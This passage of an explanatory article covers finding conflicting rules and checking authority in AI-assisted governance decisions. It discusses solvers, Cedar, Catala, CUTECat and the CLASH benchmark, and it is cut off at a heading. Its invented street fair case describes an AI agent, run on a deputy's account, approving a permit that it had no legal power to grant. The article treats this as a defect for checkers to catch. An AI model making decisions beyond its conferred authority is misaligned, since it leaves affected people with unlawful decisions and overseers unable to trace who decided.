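# Detecting Conflicting Rules and Checking Authority in AI-Assisted Governance Decisions

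## What are a rule conflict and a failure of authority?

A governance decision applies or changes the rules of a state or an organisation, for example by granting a permit, ending a grant or repealing a regulation. Many officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read the rules, recommend an outcome and sometimes carry it out. Denver, Louisville and Honolulu use AI to check housing permit applications for errors, according to MATR's *AI Tools Slash Housing Permit Delays in U.S. Cities* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes AI agents that handle permits and benefits claims. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems.

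A governance decision can stand only if it meets two conditions, and a better model guarantees neither. First, it must be possible to follow all the rules behind the decision at once. If two of them conflict in the case at hand, any decision breaks one. Second, whoever made the decision must have had authority, which is the power to make a valid decision under the law or an organisation's rules. Lawyers call an act done without legal power *ultra vires*, and a court can set it aside.

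### An invented example: the street fair permit

The city, the rules and the people in this example are invented. Four rules govern public events:

- **R1** (ordinance): the Events Director decides permits for events of more than 500 people.
- **R2** (department policy, 2024): the department approves a complete, paid application within 5 working days.
- **R3** (ordinance, 2021): the city issues no permit before the 10th working day after filing.
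- **R4** (ordinance): the Director may delegate decisions on events of up to 1,000 people to the Deputy, who may not delegate further.

An ordinance is a law that the city council passes, and a department policy is the department's own instruction to its staff. Delegation means passing one's authority to someone else, usually within limits. Here, the Director has signed the delegation that R4 allows.

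The Deputy has a long queue. To shorten it, the Deputy connects an AI agent to the permit system through the Deputy's own account and tells it to clear the complete applications. An organiser files a complete, paid application for a street fair of 800 people. On the fourth working day the agent approves it, and the Deputy never opens the file. In this city, the system issues a permit at the moment of approval.

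### From written rule to recorded decision

A decision pipeline is the series of steps from the written rules, through software or a model, to a decision that takes effect. The street fair application went through six steps: the rules, their encoding, the model's proposal, the approval, the execution and the record.

A check for conflicts belongs at the start, because R2 and R3 conflict whether or not anyone has applied. The department could have found the conflict in 2024 by comparing its draft policy with the ordinances.

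Next, somebody encodes the rules as program code or, for a language model, as a prompt (the written instructions that the model receives). In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, writes that he expects mistakes in translating law for machines to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct when agencies automate. Encoding can also hide a conflict. Suppose the Deputy's prompt contains R2 but leaves out R3. The agent's instructions are then consistent, but every approval before day 10 is unlawful. So somebody has to compare the encoded rules with the full set of written rules, as well as with each other. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, calls for testing of the encoded rules. It also tells agencies to identify legislative authority for the decision and, separately, for automating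 it.

The model then reads the application and recommends an outcome. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, includes this among the tasks that a computer may take over, along with commentary on the law, preliminary assessments, data matching and the decision itself. A recommendation changes nobody's legal position, so a model needs no legal power to make one. But the recommendation does need to be checked against the facts of the case, such as the size of the event and the date of filing.

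The legal position changes at approval, and authority matching belongs at this stage. Authority matching means checking that the person, body or system making a decision has the authority to make it. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) advises that, under federal law, a computer system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, and the legislation must nominate an office-holder with ultimate responsibility.

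Human involvement in a decision does not guarantee that it was made with proper authority. Revenue NSW, the New South Wales revenue agency, automated its garnishee orders, which let a creditor collect a debt from money that a third party, such as a bank, holds for the debtor. The state's Ombudsman sought legal advice, and counsel concluded that the practice was unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019 because no authorised person had done the reasoning the law required. The agency then added a manual step, but counsel thought this was also insufficient, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes an Australian aged care system that limited the human role by design. Assessors collected the data, a tool turned the data into a funding level, and the assessors could not override the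 result.

Execution is the step at which the city issues the permit and closes the street. An automatic check at this step can block any action that lacks a valid approval for exactly that action. The invented city has no point at which to run this check, because one click both approves and issues the permit.

Finally, the record should show who decided, under which delegation, on which version of the rules and why. Miller lists adequate documentation as a requirement of good decision-making, separate from proper authorisation. In the street fair case, the log contains the Deputy's account name and nothing about the agent, so an auditor who checked authority from the log alone would find nothing wrong. Public disclosure can also be poor. iTnews reported that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only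 four disclosed that they did so.

### When two rules conflict

Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, a paper on finding contradictions in organisations' policies, give a definition with two conditions. Two rules conflict if some situation falls within the scope of both, and no single course of action can satisfy both. Scope means the people, actions and times to which a rule applies. In symbols, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of situations that two rules cover, and let $A_1(s)$ and $A_2(s)$ be the courses of action that satisfy each rule in situation $s$. The rules conflict when

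$$\text{there is some } s \in S_1 \cap S_2 \text{ with } A_1(s) \cap A_2(s) = \emptyset.$$

Take a university with one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff. The two policies make different demands, and a program that compared only their wording might well report a contradiction. But no employee falls under both, so $S_1 \cap S_2$ is empty and Sami and colleagues count no conflict. (This depends on the university's definitions. If it hired a lecturer on a temporary contract and both policies covered that person, the scopes would overlap after all.)

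Rules can also overlap without conflicting. If one policy requires at least 10 days' notice of leave and another requires the same employee to give at least 20, an employee who gives 20 days' notice satisfies both.

R2 and R3 meet both conditions. Both rules apply to every complete, paid application. If $t$ is the working day of approval, R2 requires $t \le 5$ and R3 requires $t \ge 10$, and no number satisfies both. Refusing the application would break R2, which calls for approval. Once someone has written the rules in a formal language, a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, can prove the conflict. The result depends on the city approving an application and issuing the permit on the same day. If these happened on different days, the department could approve on day 5, issue on day 10 and follow both rules.

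Real conflicts often arise as this one did, when different people revise different documents at different times. Sami and colleagues found one in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel manual. One volume gives people on a re-employment list precedence over military spouses in hiring. Another requires the manager to select a military spouse who is among the best qualified. A manager with one vacancy and one candidate of each kind cannot obey both rules.

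Permissions are harder than duties to fit into the definition of a rule conflict. Stephen Munzer, a legal philosopher, examined the idea that rules conflict exactly when nobody can conform to both at once. This works for two duties. If one rule orders doctors to treat people they find injured on the roadway and another forbids it, every doctor who comes upon an accident breaks one of them. But if one rule forbids treatment and the other permits it, a doctor who drives past breaks neither rule, while a doctor who stops breaks the prohibition despite having express permission. In *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973), Munzer counts this as a conflict, at least when somebody acts on the permission. He does not extend this to every pair of permissions. If passengers may board an hour before departure and may also decline to, the two permissions don't conflict, even though no passenger can do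 both.

The same difficulty would appear in the permit case if R2 said only that the department *may* approve within 5 days. The department could wait until day 10 and comply with both rules, so a strict test would report no conflict. Yet an official who relied on R2 to approve on day 4 would still breach R3. International lawyers face this problem in trade law, where a treaty can permit a restriction that another rule forbids. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues that the narrow definition is a mistake, partly because it prevents the usual principles for resolving conflicts from being applied to such a pair. Sami and colleagues include permission against prohibition among their seven types of contradiction, although a literal reading of their second condition would exclude it. Their practice seems the better guide for anyone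 building a checker, because an official who relies on the permission needs to be warned about the prohibition.

Another of their types of conflict occurs when two clauses each give a different official the final say over the same request. Authority matching cannot give a reliable answer until somebody resolves the conflict, because the answer depends on which clause the checker reads.

### Ability, permission and power

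People often confuse three questions about an act: whether someone is able to do it, whether they are allowed to do it, and whether doing it has legal effect. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated the third question from the other two in the early twentieth century. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* summarises Hohfeld's concept of a legal power as an ability to change legal relationships by some course of conduct.

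Selling a bicycle shows the difference. The owner has the power to sell it, so ownership passes when the owner and a buyer agree. A friend who has borrowed the bicycle has permission to ride it and is able to hand it to a buyer. Under the ordinary common-law rule, however, the friend's "sale" doesn't transfer ownership, and the owner can demand the bicycle back. If the owner has promised a sister never to sell, the owner no longer has permission to sell, at least as far as the sister is concerned, but a sale would still transfer ownership.

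Taken literally, Hohfeld's definition of a power covers even a vandal, whose act creates a duty to pay for the damage. *Conflict of legal norms* (2015) defines the narrower sense that matters for governance decisions as the competence to achieve a valid legal result through an act such as a promise, a transfer of property or a judicial decision. Authority, as defined above, is a power in this narrower sense.

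Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, illustrate the difference with canon law, under which a man who leaves the priesthood keeps the power to give sacraments and loses only the permission to use it. They also observe that computer systems generally merge the two concepts. When a database administrator grants a user a privilege, the user becomes both allowed and able to do something at once. This is convenient inside the database, but a legal power comes from somewhere else. The permit system accepts the agent because it accepts the Deputy's account, and neither step involves R4.

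*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, separating an agent's technical capability, the role its instructions assign to it and its operational authority. The paper gives the example of a research agent that can prepare a valid request to a broker but is not authorized to place an order. Telling an agent in its prompt that it is a permit officer does not expand its authority. Calling a system an "agent" does not give it authority either. In law, an agent usually acts with powers that somebody has conferred, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition does not require legal authority to act.

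For the street fair, from day 10 onwards, the three questions have these answers:

| Who approves | Able to? | Permitted to? | Has the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Director, after the mayor has said to sign nothing this week | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Deputy, locked out of the permit system | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AI agent on the Deputy's account | Yes | Yes, by the Deputy | No |

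The Deputy might object that the agent is only a tool, like a pen, and that the approval was therefore the Deputy's own, but the Deputy did not read the application. The objection would probably succeed if the Deputy had read it, decided, and left the agent to fill in the form. Courts accept that an official need not personally perform every step of a function, which lawyers call the Carltona principle after an English case. Miller thinks this reasoning could extend to some automated tools. But the principle rests on necessity, not efficiency, and an official who holds a discretion must keep exercising it.

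The Deputy also could not have delegated the decision to the agent, even without the ban in R4. On Miller's account of Australian law, a statutory function can be given only to a legal person, and a computer system is not one. A legislature can still arrange for a machine to do the work. iTnews reports that a 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computer systems make determinations that involve discretion. Miller would say that such a law may change the official's function from deciding cases to running the machine that decides them, but that it gives the machine no power.

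### Two defects in one approval

The approval of the street fair is defective in content because it came on day 4 and R3 allows no permit before day 10. It is also defective in authority because under R1 the Director decides on an event of 800 people, and R4 delegates that power only as far as the Deputy.

Fixing one defect does not fix the other. If the Director had personally approved the fair on day 4, the Director would have had the power to do so, but the permit would still have breached R3. If the council had repealed R3 the year before, day 4 would have been a lawful day for a permit, but the agent would still have had no power to grant one.

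A court might not separate a rule conflict from a failure of authority. Miller breaks proper authorisation into three requirements: the legal power to make the decision exists, the person deciding holds it, and the decision stays within its scope. A judge could read R3 as a limit on the scope of the power, which would make a permit issued on day 4 *ultra vires* whoever signed it. The two checks would remain separate in practice, because the conflict check needs the text of the rules and the filing date, while the authority check needs the decision-maker's identity and the signed delegation.

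The city could still give the organiser a sound permit, but the Director or the Deputy would have to consider the application afresh and approve it on day 10 or later. That decision would miss the deadline in R2, so it would be sound only if the ordinance prevails over the department's policy, as an ordinance normally does.

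## How can conflicts be proved when rules are written in a formal language?

A solver can prove that R2 and R3 conflict, but only after someone has written both rules as formulas. Each formula has a condition, which states when the rule applies, and an outcome, which the rule requires or forbids.

### Two queries for R2 and R3

Five variables are enough for these two rules. Let $f$ mean that somebody has filed an application, $c$ that it is complete, $p$ that the applicant has paid, and $a$ that the city approves. Let $t$ be the working day of approval. The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and $\rightarrow$ means "if … then".

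| Rule | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | $c \wedge p$ | $a \wedge t \le 5$ |
| R3 | $f$ | $a \rightarrow t \ge 10$ |

R2 requires an approval and sets a deadline for it. R3 only forbids an early approval, so a city that refuses the application complies with R3.

The first query is whether both conditions can hold at once:

$$f \wedge c \wedge p$$

The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives an example, which here is any complete, paid application. The second query adds the two outcomes:

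$$f \wedge c \wedge p \wedge (a \wedge t \le 5) \wedge (a \rightarrow t \ge 10)$$

This time the solver returns "unsatisfiable". R2 makes $a$ true, R3 then forces $t \ge 10$, and no number is both at least 10 and at most 5. Proving the conflict requires both results, because the longer formula would also be unsatisfiable if the conditions could never hold together.

These formulas use a single $t$ for both approval and issue. If each had its own variable, the second query would be satisfiable, so the person encoding the rules can create or remove a conflict without noticing.

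Permissions have to be checked differently. If R2 only permitted approval within 5 days, the second query would be satisfiable and the checker would miss the clash with R3. To catch it, the checker has to add the permitted act, $a \wedge t \le 5$, as if an official were going to perform it.

The first query also depends on facts that the rules may not mention. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) tested classroom privacy norms with Z3, a widely used solver. Survey respondents had approved 315 of 1,411 norms, and the solver checked whether these would allow any information flow that respondents had rejected. Z3 proved that they would not if each person had only one role. Clashes became possible only when the encoding allowed people to have two roles, as when a teaching assistant is also a student.

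The two queries can miss a conflict that arises in only some of the situations where the rules overlap. Suppose R3 required a wait of one working day for every 100 people expected. A fair for 300 people could get its permit on day 4, so the second query would be satisfiable. But a fair for 800 people could not get a permit in time, because the wait would be 8 days and the deadline is 5. To find this conflict, the solver has to look for an event size for which *no* day works, which is a harder kind of query. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls this a situational conflict: some feasible situation triggers a rule and leaves no way to go on and satisfy all the rules. If every situation that triggers the rule has this result, the paper calls the conflict vacuous.

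The rules have to be checked all together, because three rules can conflict when no two of them do. For example, one rule might require a permit to be issued by day 12, another might ban permits before day 10, and a third might close the office from day 10 to day 12. Any two of these rules can be followed together, but no day satisfies all three.

Checking every pair is also a lot of work, since 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs. *Static conflict detection for a policy language*, by Trieu, Dockins and Tolmach, describes a compiler that reduces this work. The compiler first makes a broad list of the combinations of actions that might conflict, then checks that list with a solver.

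### Cedar: a prohibition always wins

Cedar is a language for writing access policies, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses it in its products. Each policy starts with "permit" or "forbid" and then states who may or may not do what, to which resource and under which conditions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how the system decides a request:

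1. It selects the policies that could apply to the request.
2. It evaluates each of them and keeps those that match.
3. It allows the request if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. Otherwise it denies the request.

In their example, a to-do list application, one policy permits any user to create a list and another forbids interns from creating one. When Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list, both policies match and Cedar denies the request. The same request always gets the same answer, whatever the order of the policies. Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

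When Cedar denies a request, it returns the identifiers of the "forbid" policies that matched but not those of the "permit" policies they overrode, so little of the conflict is visible afterwards. If a policy causes an error, for instance by referring to a missing attribute, Cedar ignores it when deciding, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If the faulty policy was a prohibition, a request that it should have blocked can go through. Cedar lists the errors with its decision, and a separate validator can catch most of them before anyone uses the policies.

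Conflict detection is a separate step, which developers can run before they deploy their policies. A program called a symbolic compiler translates the policies into formulas that cover every possible request, and a solver then searches for a request with some unwanted property. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists what its command-line tool looks for in a set of policies:

- a "permit" that adds nothing, because another one already allows all the same requests
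- a "permit" whose conditions contradict each other, so that it can never apply
- a "permit" with no effect, because a "forbid" blocks everything it allows
- a type of action for which the policies deny every request.

The tool can also compare an old set of policies with a new one and report whether the new set allows more, less or the same. In the announcement's example, a photo-sharing service lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public ones. A developer splits this policy into three simpler ones, including a "forbid" for private photos. The tool reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, allows less, because owners can no longer open their private photos. Cutler and colleagues found that encoding and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average for their example policies.

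AWS proved in Lean that the tool's answers are correct under the policies' formal meaning. When the tool reports that a property holds, it holds for every request, and when the tool reports a violation, some real request causes it. For the check that a policy never matches, the Cedar project's documentation explains that the second guarantee means that if the formula is satisfiable, there is a concrete case in which the policy does match.

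In the street fair example, a literal encoding of R2 permits approval of a complete, paid application up to day 5, and an encoding of R3 forbids any approval before day 10. On day 4, Cedar would deny approval because of R3. On day 12, it would deny approval because no "permit" policy would match any more. With only these two policies, no application could ever be approved, even though every decision would follow Cedar's rules. The analysis tool would detect this, since the "forbid" policy blocks everything that the "permit" policy allows. It would not give the same warning for the interns, because the policy on creating lists still works for everyone else. To find such partial overlaps, a developer would have to write a query for a request that matches both policies.

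Rewriting R2 as a "permit" also loses the duty that the original rule imposes on the department, because Cedar policies only allow or block requests. A denial on day 4 keeps the city from breaking R3, but Cedar cannot record that the city will now break R2.

### Catala: defaults and exceptions

Catala is a programming language for statutes that calculate something, such as a tax or a benefit. Such laws tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, often many articles later or in another legal code. *Catala* (2021) introduced the language, which is built on a logic of defaults and exceptions so that each paragraph of law can have its own piece of code. Lawyers and programmers write the code together, directly below the legal text.

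When the program needs a value such as a tax rate, it collects all the definitions of that value and checks which ones apply. Catala's tutorial chapter *Conditional definitions and exceptions* describes four possible outcomes. If no definition applies, the program stops with an error. If only one applies, the program uses it. If several apply and one is an exception to all the others, the program uses that one. Otherwise, it stops and reports a conflict, naming the articles involved.

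Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a small invented tax law as an example. The rate is 20%, but it is 10% for households with an income of 10,000 dollars or less, and 15% for households with three or more children. In Catala's underlying notation, the exceptions come first and the default comes after the bar:

$$\langle\, \text{income} \le 10{,}000 : 10\%,\;\; \text{children} \ge 3 : 15\% \;\mid\; \text{true} : 20\% \,\rangle$$

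A poor household with three children meets both exceptions. Neither has priority, so Catala reports a conflict. A lawyer must then decide which rate applies, perhaps on the principle that ambiguity should favour the citizen. A programmer records the decision by making one rule an exception to the other. Nobody needs to rank two exceptions that can never apply together, such as one for incomes below 10,000 dollars and one for incomes above 100,000.

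Catala's test is slightly broader than the definition of a rule conflict, because it reports an error even when both exceptions give the same result. If both set the rate at 10%, an official could follow both, but the program would still stop.

An error that appears only when a real family applies comes too late. Goutagny and colleagues therefore built CUTECat, which looks for conflicts in advance. It runs the program on one concrete household and records each condition that the run met or failed. It then reverses one of these conditions and asks Z3 for a household that fits the new combination, and repeats this until no untried combination remains. For the small tax law, four households are enough:

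| Income (dollars) | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 3 | Conflict |
| 10,000.01 | 2 | 20% |
| 10,000.01 | 3 | 15% |

Catala's *Module Verification.Conditions* documents a related feature of the compiler, which generates a formula to check that a definition can never return a conflict.

### What the French housing benefits revealed

The largest test so far used the law on French housing benefits, which pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that the law's 106 pages became 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing the code side by side, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours.

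The team found two plain mistakes in the published rules by reading the law closely enough to program it. An executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing. The government corrected both in an order of 29 July 2022. A solver would not have flagged the €459. Encoding French family benefits had already exposed a bug in the official software, according to *Catala*.

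In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) explain that the team wanted to compare the law with the official housing-benefit code but could not, because the benefits agency had published one version of the code in a form they found unreadable and had not published the other. They could still see traces of programmers' choices in the application forms. One form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made the calculation easier. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a longer account of the same study, sorts such unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". It describes errors in published legal texts as a normal part of administrative work.

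Goutagny and colleagues later ran CUTECat on a program containing the rules for rented housing, which was 19,655 lines long including the legal text. In 6 hours and 37 minutes, CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases and found one real conflict. The law has one set of rules for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the administrations which rule applied, but they thought the case unlikely and never answered.

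The tool found only one conflict in so much law, but these rules had been in force for years, and Goutagny and colleagues expected few errors in them. They also planted 20 errors in the program to see what the tool would miss, and it found all 20, in 0.55 seconds on average. The planted errors either left a case without a rule or made two exceptions conflict, which are the faults that Catala reports. The test therefore doesn't show how well the tool would detect a misreading of the statute.

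CUTECat could miss a conflict that occurs only on certain dates, which would matter to a permit office. It only partly supports dates and lists, because adding months or years is hard to express in a form that Z3 can use. For these operations it relies on the particular values it tries. It also generated some households that its developers believe cannot exist, such as overseas families in a housing zone found only on the mainland. Somebody who knows the law has to rule these out.

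### Settling a conflict silently or reporting it

When two rules conflict, Cedar applies its built-in priority and returns an answer, while Catala stops until a person has chosen. Rego, another language for access policies, is closer to Catala. A Rego program reports an error if two rules give the same variable different values, as Open Policy Agent's *complete rules must not produce multiple outputs* explains.

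For access control, Cedar's approach makes sense. A web service has to answer each request quickly, and locking out an intern usually does less harm than letting in an intruder. A government office can't assume that refusal is the safe choice. If it refuses a benefit or a permit because two rules conflict, the applicant suffers for a drafting error and may never learn of it. In law, there is also no general reason for a prohibition to override a permission, because priority depends on things like the rank and date of the rules.

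Reporting a conflict also has drawbacks. If the program stops, the family gets no money, and a report is useful only if somebody with the authority to settle the question replies, which the French administrations did not do. An organisation that wants to use a built-in priority can avoid many of these problems by running the analysis before deployment, sending each overlap to a person, and recording the answer. In Catala, that answer becomes part of the code, so later readers can see which article prevails over which.

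### Limits of a proof

A proof of consistency applies only to the formulas, which may misstate the law. In an example from the Catala tutorial, an invented Article 5 taxes incomes above $100,000 at 30%, and Article 6 reduces that rate to 25% in overseas territories. In Catala, an exception does not inherit the conditions of the rule it modifies. If the programmer forgets to repeat the income condition in Article 6, a childless person overseas who earns $50,000 pays 25% instead of 20%. The program reports no conflict because it treats Article 6 as a proper exception.

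Vague words have to become precise before a solver can use them. Suppose R2 told the department to approve applications "within a reasonable time". Someone could encode this as $t \le k$ and leave $k$ open. The solver could then prove that the rule conflicts with R3 exactly when $k$ is below 10, but it could not determine the value of $k$. A programmer who enters a value, whether 5 or 15, is making a legal decision. The encoding could instead leave "reasonable" as a yes-or-no input that an official fills in for each case. This keeps the judgment with the official, but the solver can then prove very little about that rule.

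Rules can also be consistent but bad. If a city repealed R2 and banned all street fairs, R2 and R3 would no longer conflict. Cedar could settle any contradiction in the photo service's faulty policies, and the developer discovered the problem only by comparing them with an earlier version that did what people wanted.

### Language models as translators

The housing-benefit project took about 1.6 hours to encode each page. At that pace, the French tax code, which has some 3,500 pages, would take around 5,600 hours, and legislators keep changing it. Researchers therefore now have language models do the translation, a task called autoformalization.

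*Know Your Limits* (2026) had several models turn legal text into code for the solver Z3. Claude, Anthropic's model, did best, but its code still had errors in roughly 25.5% of cases. Most of these were type mismatches, such as using a number where the code needs a true-or-false value. Such errors are easy to spot because they tend to make the program fail, and a person or another model can then repair them. The paper also found invented assumptions with no basis in the text, such as that a duty continues after a contract ends, which do not make a program fail. The solver sometimes reached the right answer where a model reasoning in ordinary language did not, at rates from 0.7% for GPT to 4.4% for Claude.

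*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four attempts by a model from January 2024 to translate statements into code. The researchers accepted two of the results as correct and discovered only while preparing the paper that they were wrong. One of the accepted checks always passed, whatever the facts were. The model also left out time limits unless the researchers demanded them, and this omission would erase the conflict between R2 and R3. The researchers expect newer models to translate better, but warn that the dangerous errors were "the ones that ran quietly and read plausibly".

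A reversed arrow can hide a conflict. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists reversed implications among the standard translation errors, along with wrong connectives, added or dropped negations, and confusion between "all" and "some". The correct formula for R3 is $a \rightarrow t \ge 10$. Reversed, it becomes $t \ge 10 \rightarrow a$, which requires the city to approve every application that is still open on day 10. An approval on day 4 satisfies both this formula and R2, so the solver would report that the rules are compatible.

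If a model drops a limit on a rule's scope, such as "temporary staff only", the solver may report a conflict that does not exist. If the model adds a condition that is not in the original rule, two rules that overlap may seem to apply to different people, so the solver will miss their conflict. False alarms waste time, but somebody will at least look at them.

One way to catch such errors is to translate each rule into logic twice and compare the results. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this to Texas statutes. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, at least one translation step went wrong. The method needs no correct answer for comparison, which helps when a set of statutes uses close to 200 separate predicates and checking everything by hand is impractical.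 But if the model drops the same condition both times, the versions match and the error goes undetected. The method also translates each rule separately, so it can lose definitions and exceptions in other sections. This is a serious gap for conflict detection because conflicts often lie between documents.

No automatic test can guarantee that a formula means the same as the law it translates. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on translating tax law, notes that a program can compile and run and still contain a different rule from the statute. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) concluded that no automated system could confirm a translation with high certainty, and that even experts may need time to find the error in a plausible one. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), on the European Union's data protection law, keeps people in the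 process because models can produce fluent logic that is formally wrong.

Reviewers do not need to read formulas. A lawyer may not be able to tell whether an arrow in a formula points the right way, but can easily see that a permit on day 4 is unlawful. Goutagny and colleagues designed CUTECat's output for such readers. By default, Z3 tends to produce incomes like 10,000.01 dollars, so in CUTECat it is set to look for round numbers first. In a test on housing benefits, about 87% of 17,435 cases had amounts in multiples of 100. A lawyer can work through these cases by hand and compare the results with the statute.

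## How well do language models find conflicts in rules written in ordinary language?

Most rules exist only as prose, and few organisations will pay lawyers and programmers for weeks of work to turn a staff handbook into formulas. A language model can read the handbook as it is. But before a model can judge whether two clauses conflict, something has to find them among all the others, which is the harder step.

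### Too many pairs to read

Sami and colleagues worked with 100 policy documents from a local government, which together contain 1,755 clauses. Any clause might conflict with any other, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{1755 \times 1754}{2} = 1{,}539{,}135.$$

A person who spent ten seconds on each pair and never slept would finish in about six months.

Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick one whole document at a time and asked for every contradiction in it. Both models found over 90% of the conflicts, but more than 86% of the reports were false alarms. A model that sees one document at a time also can't find a conflict between two documents.

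### How CLASH narrows the search

CLASH, the system that Sami and colleagues built, first picks out pairs of clauses that might conflict, using little computation, and then checks those pairs more carefully. It splits the documents into sentences and treats each sentence as a clause. A clause can be ambiguous on its own. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might concern leave, overtime or purchases. CLASH therefore gives a small model, GPT-5 mini, a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. The model writes one sentence on what the clause does and whom it covers, which CLASH puts in front of the clause.

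Next, another model turns each clause, with its added sentence, into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can quickly find the nearest neighbours of any clause. But a rule's nearest neighbours are often rules that agree with it. To bring contradictions closer, GPT-5 mini writes a clause that would contradict the original. For R3, which bans street fair permits before the 10th working day, it might write "The city issues permits within a few days of filing", which reads more like R2 than R3 does.

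CLASH takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each clause $c$ and gives every neighbour $x$ a new score:

$$s(x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(h, x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(c, x)$$

Here $h$ is the invented contradiction, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two texts' embeddings, which is 1, its maximum, when the embeddings point in the same direction. Sami and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to similarity to the real clause and to the invented one. Values of 0.25 and 0.75 gave almost the same results. CLASH keeps the best 25 neighbours of each clause, which leaves about 31,000 different pairs, 2% of the original number.

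GPT-5 mini then screens these pairs in batches and is instructed to keep any that might be contradictory. This left 490 pairs for the local government.

Finally, a stronger model examines the surviving pairs one by one. Its input includes each clause with the five clauses before it and the five after it in the source document. This context matters because policies often state a general rule in one sentence and the exception in the next. Without the exception, the general rule seems to contradict another clause that is in fact compatible with it.

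### What the test contained

Collections of real policies don't come with a list of their conflicts, so Sami and colleagues created conflicts themselves. They chose 100 clauses from the local government's policies, wrote a contradicting clause for each, and put it in the same document or another one. They added 50 more conflicts to the staff regulations of the University of South Florida. The conflicts cover seven types. The examples in this table are invented and concern the city from the street fair case.

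| Type | How the clauses clash | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One requires what the other rules out | Organisers must display the permit; organisers must not display it |
| Numerical | They give different numbers for the same thing | The fee is $50; the fee is $80 |
| Temporal | Their deadlines, durations or start dates are incompatible | R2 and R3 |
| Authority | They give different offices the sole or final say over the same action | The Director gives final approval; the police chief does |
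| Process | They prescribe different procedures for the same decision | Apply online; apply in person |
| Specificity | A specific provision contradicts a general rule instead of just narrowing it | All deposits are refundable; street fair deposits are not |
| Permission and prohibition | One permits what the other prohibits | Stalls may use gas burners; stalls may not |

Authority conflicts are hard to detect because they may contain no opposing words. Each clause names a different approver, and the conflict is clear only once a reader notices that both clauses cover the same approval.

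### What the surrounding text adds

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, was the best of the four verifiers on both sets of staff policies. Sami and colleagues ran it twice on the same candidate pairs, first with the two clauses alone and then with the surrounding text:

| Documents | What GPT-5.1 read | Conflicts found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | Clauses alone | 81 of 100 | 29 | .736 | .810 | .771 |
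| Local government | With context | 76 of 100 | 5 | .938 | .760 | .840 |
| University | Clauses alone | 43 of 50 | 29 | .597 | .860 | .705 |
| University | With context | 43 of 50 | 6 | .878 | .860 | .869 |

Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, recall is the share of real conflicts that the system reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For the local government, context removed 24 false alarms but also five real conflicts. A reviewer with only an hour would probably accept that tradeoff, but a city about to adopt a new code might prefer the longer list because it includes more of the real conflicts.

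Phi-4, a much smaller model, needed the context. Given only the clauses, it confirmed every candidate that had passed the screening, so it added nothing. With context, its false alarms on the local government's policies fell from 214 to 9, but it also rejected 27 real conflicts. On the university's regulations, context barely helped Llama 4 Maverick, which raised 46 false alarms without it and 44 with it.

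CLASH, using GPT-5.1, missed 24 conflicts in the local government's policies. Eight of them never reached the verifier, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16, mostly because it treated the two clauses as governing different situations. The verifiers found 82–94% of the conflicts within a single document but only 55–59% of those between documents.

Sami and colleagues expected a verifier with search tools to do better still, but it did worse, with an F1 of .690 on the local government's policies. The model often dismissed a conflict for an irrelevant reason it found in the extra material. The sentence added before each clause raised the share of planted conflicts among the 20 nearest neighbours from 74% to 98% for the university, but only from 80% to 81% for the local government. The invented contradictions helped the local government more, raising its share to 88%.

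### Older models that compare two sentences

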